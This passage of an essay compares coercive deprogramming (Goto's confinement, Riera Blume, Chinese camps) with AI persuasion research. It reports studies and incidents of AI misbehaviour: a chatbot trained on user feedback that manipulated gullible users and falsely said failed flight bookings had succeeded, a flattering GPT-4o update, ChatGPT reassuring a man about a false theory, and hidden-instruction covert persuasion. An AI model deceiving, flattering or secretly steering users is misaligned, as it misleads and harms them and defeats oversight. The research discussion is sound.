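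Money and loyalty also affected the other side. Margaret Singer and Richard Ofshe earned fees as expert witnesses, and Szimhart, who helped write a history of deprogramming's decline, had been a deprogrammer and a defendant. We can't tell from these interests whose findings are correct, but they are a reason to give more weight to work like Barker's count of workshop guests, which other researchers could check, than to a scholar's general impression that a group is harmless or dangerous.

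### Toru Goto's twelve years

In Japan, relatives went on confining converts after the practice had collapsed in North America. They usually held the person in a flat, where a Protestant pastor or a former member often visited to argue with them. The Unification Church says this has happened to more than 4,000 of its members since the 1960s. Nobody has confirmed the total, but Japanese courts have upheld some individual claims.

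Toru Goto was 31 when his family confined him in September 1995. They kept him in flats, first in Niigata and then in Tokyo, for twelve years and five months. His brother, a former member of the church, took part. Goto went on hunger strikes and was badly undernourished when his family put him out in February 2008. He was 44 and still a believer. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

When Goto sued, his relatives said they had only wanted to talk and that he could have left. In January 2014 the Tokyo District Court awarded him about 4.8 million yen. That November the Tokyo High Court raised the award to 22 million yen and held a professional deprogrammer and a pastor liable for part of it. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 2015. The final award was a little under 5,000 yen for each day of his captivity.

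Goto's case is extreme, but it shows why rescuers can't be relied on to recognize a mistake and stop. After a month of argument, his family could have concluded that he had heard their case and rejected it. But they believed the church still controlled him, so they could take each further year of refusal as confirmation. Each year also gave them more to lose by stopping, because they would have to admit that they had taken that time from him for nothing.

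The United Nations Human Rights Committee expressed concern in 2014 about such abductions and asked Japan to protect people from them. The issue came up again after the murder of Shinzo Abe, when the government asked a court to dissolve the church. The church has responded partly by arguing that many of its accusers turned against it while their families were confining them. That is a reason to be careful with their accounts of what they believed at the time. It matters much less for their accounts of how much money they gave, which bank records can often confirm.

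### When the rescuer is a state

In a 2011 article, the sociologist James Richardson places government involvement in deprogramming on a continuum, from officials who knowingly ignore it to those who run the programme themselves. Japan's prosecutors were near the first end, as were American police who treated an abduction as a family matter.

In June 1984 police in Barcelona arrested members of a group called the Centro Esotérico de Investigaciones. A judge ordered their release, but the Catalan police drove six of them to a hotel outside the city and handed them to their families for deprogramming. They spent ten days there. For the first few days they were confined to their rooms under constant watch, with the windows boarded shut. A Spanish court later acquitted the officials and others involved because it found their motives philanthropic and well-intentioned.

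The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999). It held unanimously that Spain had violated the six members' right to liberty, a judgment that had taken them 15 years to get. The families and the private association that helped them were directly responsible for the confinement, but it could not have happened without the active co-operation of the Catalan authorities. The court saw no need to rule separately on freedom of religion.

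China is at the far end of Richardson's continuum, where the government itself has tried to make people give up beliefs it considers incorrect. In July 1999 it banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that combines exercises with moral teaching, and then sent many followers to labour camps and other centres for what it called transformation through education. Officials pressed them to sign statements renouncing the movement, and used followers who had already given in to help persuade the rest. Human rights organisations have documented torture. Patrick also used recent converts to his side and collected their statements, but he never had a network of camps or a law that made the belief itself suspect.

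China later did something similar on a much larger scale in Xinjiang, where from 2017 it detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in what it called vocational training centres. A regional regulation that year listed irregular beards and names among the signs of extremism. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Officials described the detainees as infected by extremism and quoted some who said they were grateful to have been cured.

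A government could in principle be a better rescuer than a family. It can pay its examiners the same whatever they decide, give the convert a lawyer, set a time limit and allow an appeal. States do most of this when they detain people for psychiatric treatment. These safeguards depend on an examiner who does not judge the person by their beliefs and a judge who is free to refuse. A government that has already decided a belief is a symptom is unlikely to provide such an examiner or judge.

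When the police take part, a captive also loses people she could turn to for help. Peterson, McElfish, Eilers, Scott and Miller all turned to the police or to strangers, and each found someone outside the family who thought an adult's objection was enough reason to step in. The six people in the Catalan hotel had arrived in police vehicles, so they could not expect the same help from the police.

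## AI systems that change what people believe and value

Deprogrammers had to catch a convert before they could argue with her, whereas people go to AI chatbots voluntarily and often tell them what they believe. Researchers have measured how much these conversations change people's minds, but they were not studying deprogramming. Applying their results to the rescue argument is therefore an inference, which works better for some of the argument's six premises than for others.

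### What a conversation can change

Many psychologists thought facts could do little to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, because the belief met a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something else.

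Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and by 12.3 points more in another, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both were reductions of about a fifth. The researchers followed up with participants in the first study after ten days and two months and found no significant fading. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false. Corrected data files that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the main findings stand. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice.

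The effect came mainly from evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. The usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points. This was not detectably different from the usual conversation, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about six points. In the second experiment, a single written message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation.

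Using a chatbot to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory is much closer to exit counselling than to deprogramming, because the person can know what the chatbot is trying to do, gets reasons she can check, and can stop. But a conspiracy theory is mostly a claim about events, so evidence bears directly on it, whereas a monk's vow or a devotee's love of Krishna is only partly such a claim. These experiments did not test whether a chatbot could talk anyone out of a religion.

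Chatbots can also talk people into false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, though the difference in size could be due to chance. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. With both versions, participants thought the chatbot that promoted the theory had better arguments and was more collaborative than the one that refuted it. People may therefore feel well informed and well treated whether they have moved towards the truth or away from it, which is one more reason to treat their later approval as weak evidence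 that the change was for the better.

Instructing the model to use only accurate claims gave the truth an advantage. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. It could still raise belief partly because it could select true facts that suggested a false conclusion. In the studies without this instruction, correcting the chatbot's false claims immediately afterwards reduced belief to below its starting level.

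AI systems can also change political opinions, though less durably. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Filling the argument with facts increased the effect more than any other strategy they tried, while tailoring it to the individual added less than one point.

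Hackenburg and his co-authors rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their stated opinions.

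### Persuasion that users do not know about

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment closer to what a secretive rescuer might do. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

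After eight weeks, opinions in that group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign moved opinions by roughly 1 percentage point and the open conversation by roughly 21.

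Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never encountered its argument, because they never gave the assistant an opening to make it. Limited exposure does not fully explain how far people's views shifted, since the users whose habits gave the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. People also partly noticed the campaign, rating the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

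These results count against the premise of necessity. Openness worked far better than secrecy here, and in *Just the Facts* a warning did not measurably weaken the effect, so it is harder for a rescuer to argue that he has to work secretly because people resist open correction. He can still reply, as defenders of deprogramming did, that open argument needs someone willing to listen. Velez and colleagues also tested only one issue, with deliberately restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion, so a determined company might do better. They note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

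### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

An AI system becomes a rescuer in the deprogrammers' sense when it acts on a judgement that a person's stated wishes should not count. Changing someone's mind at her request, or in an open argument, is not a rescue in this sense. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal that could supply such a judgement. It concerns what goal to give a future AI far more capable than any human. Obeying people might be disastrous, because they make mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thought the AI should aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and should act where those wishes agree.

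Fred is like the man on Mill's unsafe bridge. He is wrong about one fact, and would say so as soon as he opened the box. Extrapolating further is much riskier. A father who thinks Nina would leave her movement if she understood it better is relying on an imagined Nina, and a member of the movement who thinks her father would join is likewise relying on an imagined version of him. Each can use a prediction about the other to dismiss what the other actually says. In the rescue argument's terms, this gives a person's refusal no weight without first showing that they are incapable of deciding.

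Yudkowsky intended this for humanity as a whole, not as a licence to correct individuals, and one of his aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. But the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin had seen the danger in such reasoning in 1958. He described rulers who claimed to know what people's "real" selves wanted and coerced them in the name of those selves. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would choose if he were someone else as what he actually chooses.

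Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add practical objections in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Nobody can put a person into the ideal state and ask her what she wants there. The system has to infer it from the answers of the actual person, and there is no reliable way to separate her values from her moods and errors. Someone must also decide which version of her has authority, which is a moral choice that can't be settled by collecting more data.

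Even a system that picked the right version might not benefit her. Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If an AI serves that ambition by encouraging him, he becomes a poet and dislikes it.

A defender can rightly say that every good helper extrapolates a little. A doctor assumes that a patient would want to know about a drug's side effects, but the doctor then tells her about them. The obvious way to test the forecast that Nina would leave if she knew more is to offer her the information. If she reads it, understands it and stays, the forecast was wrong. An AI that acts on the forecast without telling her gives up the best evidence it could have had about whether the forecast was right.

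### Training on approval that the system can influence

A system might also change people's values without anyone deciding that it should. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, adjusting the model so that its answers score better. If the answers also change the people who rate them, the training can reward the model for changing those people in ways that lead them to give higher ratings.

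Carroll and his co-authors show this with an imaginary user named Bob. In each conversation, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy material. At first, Bob gives 10 points if the system leaves him alone and takes away 100 if it shows him the material. But one conversation with the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He then gives 100 points for more material and takes away 100 if the system leaves him alone. Bob scores each conversation by the values he holds when it begins, and the system's score is the total of those points.

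| Number of conversations | Total if the system always leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows him the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system loses 100 points once, while Bob still objects, and gains 100 every time after that, so from the third conversation onwards it scores best by changing him. This happens without anyone programming the system to spread conspiracy theories, and it does not require the system to have an opinion about them.

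If only Bob's verdict at the end counts, the system does best by changing him even if there is just one conversation, because the new Bob gives it 100 points and the old one would have given 10. This scoring rule uses the same reasoning as the argument from later endorsement. Carroll and his co-authors do not mention deprogramming, but they compare this rule with a standard way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it.

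A system that counts only Bob's original values protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one even if he later has second thoughts. The researchers compared eight such rules and found that each could either reward objectionable influence or forbid nearly everything. The most cautious rule allows the system to do only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that means leaving him alone. Under the same rule, a family could not seize a convert, because the person she is now objects, but it could tell her she has a room at home if she ever wants one.

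A second story with the same numbers matters most for the premise of restoration. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After she exercises, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Most people would think the system had harmed Bob and helped Diana, but a developer looking only at the scores could not tell the cases apart, just as no one could tell from a convert's thanks whether deprogramming had restored her.

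The Bob and Diana examples are only arithmetic, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced similar behaviour in a real model. They took a small chatbot with ordinary safety training and trained it further on the approval of simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, if those users would reward it for agreeing. It also told users that failed flight bookings had gone through.

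The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users gullible. The model learned to identify these users from cues in what it knew about them and to manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it produced justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. Other AI models played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with people.

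A milder case occurred in April 2025 in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

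### When a chatbot has helped to form the belief

AI systems can also do harm by interfering too little, and some people have been harmed because a chatbot went along with their false beliefs. In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, who spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking with ChatGPT about a mathematical theory he thought could change the world. He asked it more than 50 times whether he was deluding himself, and it kept reassuring him that he wasn't. He stopped believing the theory after he asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

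OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. The chatbot did not necessarily cause these problems, since many people would have had them anyway. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported that, among 981 people asked to use ChatGPT for four weeks, those who used it most were also lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use could have caused the loneliness and dependence or resulted from them, because participants chose how much to use it.

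These cases support a better argument than most that deprogrammers offered. If a chatbot has spent three weeks praising a man's false theory, continuing to agree with him is not staying out of his affairs. It is also easier to check where the belief came from. A parent had to guess what had happened at a retreat, but there is a complete record of what the chatbot told Brooks. The experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that evidence can sway even committed believers, though the participants were survey respondents, not psychiatric patients.

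A chatbot should therefore stop confirming what is false and explain why it is false, which overrides nobody. Brooks had asked for an honest opinion, and giving him one on the first of his 50 requests would have respected his wishes better than reassurance did. The system would be carrying out a rescue, in the deprogrammers' sense, if it concluded that he was unfit to judge, hid this conclusion from him, and spent the following weeks steering him towards the beliefs it preferred.

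A system would often be wrong about who needed such treatment. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent, 700 of every million users are in trouble. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would find 630 people in trouble and flag 9,993 who were not. Only about 6 per cent of the people it flagged would need help. The two detector rates are invented, and probably better than a real detector would achieve.

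The harm depends on how the system responds. The 9,993 lose little if it asks a flagged user whether he has slept and suggests showing his theory to a friend, but it wrongs all of them if it secretly tries to undermine their convictions. Religion makes the errors more likely, because a woman who says that God has told her to give up her career may be manic or about to enter a convent. In Katz, the parents' psychiatrist took devotion for a symptom even after meeting the converts.

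Immediate danger to life can justify intervening, as it could for deprogrammers. If someone says he is about to kill himself, a chatbot should urge him to get help and tell him where to find it. But as in the Eilers case, the emergency would not justify trying to change his beliefs afterwards.

### What the rules forbid

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion, but the technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that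 break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the Act's prohibition requires harm, it may not cover manipulation that is meant to help. A company that secretly used deceptive techniques to move people out of a religion could say that it had done them good. A court would then have to decide whether losing one's faith is a harm and whether the technique had impaired anyone's judgement. The Act's preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment to which the patient has explicitly consented, but deprogrammers could never have met that condition.

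Two leading developers have published stricter rules for their own models, which apply even where there is no harm. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that its model Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It also says that influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign, so a secret attempt to rescue someone from their beliefs fails this test even if the motive is kind.

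The constitution also accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a limited form of extrapolated volition. This standard does little harm when the question is whether someone wants to learn to write code or just wants the code, because Claude can ask. It would do more harm if Claude used it to set aside an answer the person had already given.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance for conversations with people who may be delusional or manic. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing false ideas. It should also avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on the model, and should support people's ties with others, whereas the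 Unification Church did not let recruits telephone their parents.

Models do not always follow such documents. In one study, Costello and colleagues asked four leading models, with their normal safeguards in place, to promote conspiracy theories and told them they could invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97 per cent of conversations, and 41 per cent of the claims it made for the conspiracies were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 per cent, and more often argued against the theory. The difference suggests that developers can build models that resist such requests, and that publishing a rule does not show that a developer has done so.

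### Easy exit and few witnesses

The greatest difference from deprogramming is that a chatbot user can end the conversation, with no boarded windows or relatives standing guard to stop her. This removes false imprisonment, the central wrong in the American deprogramming cases, but not deception, the central wrong in Molko. A user who does not know that a system is trying to change her has no reason to leave, just as Nina had no reason to refuse dinner.

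Leaving may also become harder. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot already has what Zablocki called exit costs. These would be higher for someone who relied on one system to handle her money, messages and medical appointments. An AI with that much control could pressure her without arguing.

A single AI system can reach far more people than any deprogrammer. By 1980 Ted Patrick claimed a little over 2,000 cases in nine years. In about eight weeks, the secretly persuasive assistant in the experiment by Velez and his co-authors had more than 92,000 conversations and raised its subject in roughly 3,100 of them, using a few hundred words of instructions and no staff. A mistake can also affect more people. Galen Kelly wronged one person when he seized the wrong woman, but if a developer gives a widely used model a mistaken idea of which beliefs are unhealthy, the model can repeat the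 mistake with everyone who holds them.

Few of these people would have anything to report. Seized converts could appeal to the police or to strangers, because anyone could see that something was happening to them. A person whose opinions shift a little over months of private conversation has no single event to report, and may never connect the change with its cause. However, chatbot conversations can be recorded, while deprogramming sessions in motel rooms left no transcript. Velez and his co-authors observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could look for it by asking a system the same questions over time. This would work best for detecting a change that affects everybody, and less well for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only with the few users it could exploit.

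A chatbot does not get tired and can produce relevant facts faster than any former member. So far, skill seems to matter more than persistence, since one good argument had far more effect than eight weeks of hints. This is somewhat reassuring when the argument is open and accurate. But the person talking to the chatbot has little chance to check its claims as they arrive, and the most persuasive systems tend to make more false claims.

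The premise that the rescuer is fit to decide is no stronger for AI than it was for Patrick. A developer earns money when people keep using its product, so it has a reason to flatter them, and its owners or its government may prefer some convictions to others. The model has no family hopes or lost years to justify, but it was trained to produce answers that somebody approved of. Asking it whether it is impartial would not settle the matter, because the same training shaped its answer.
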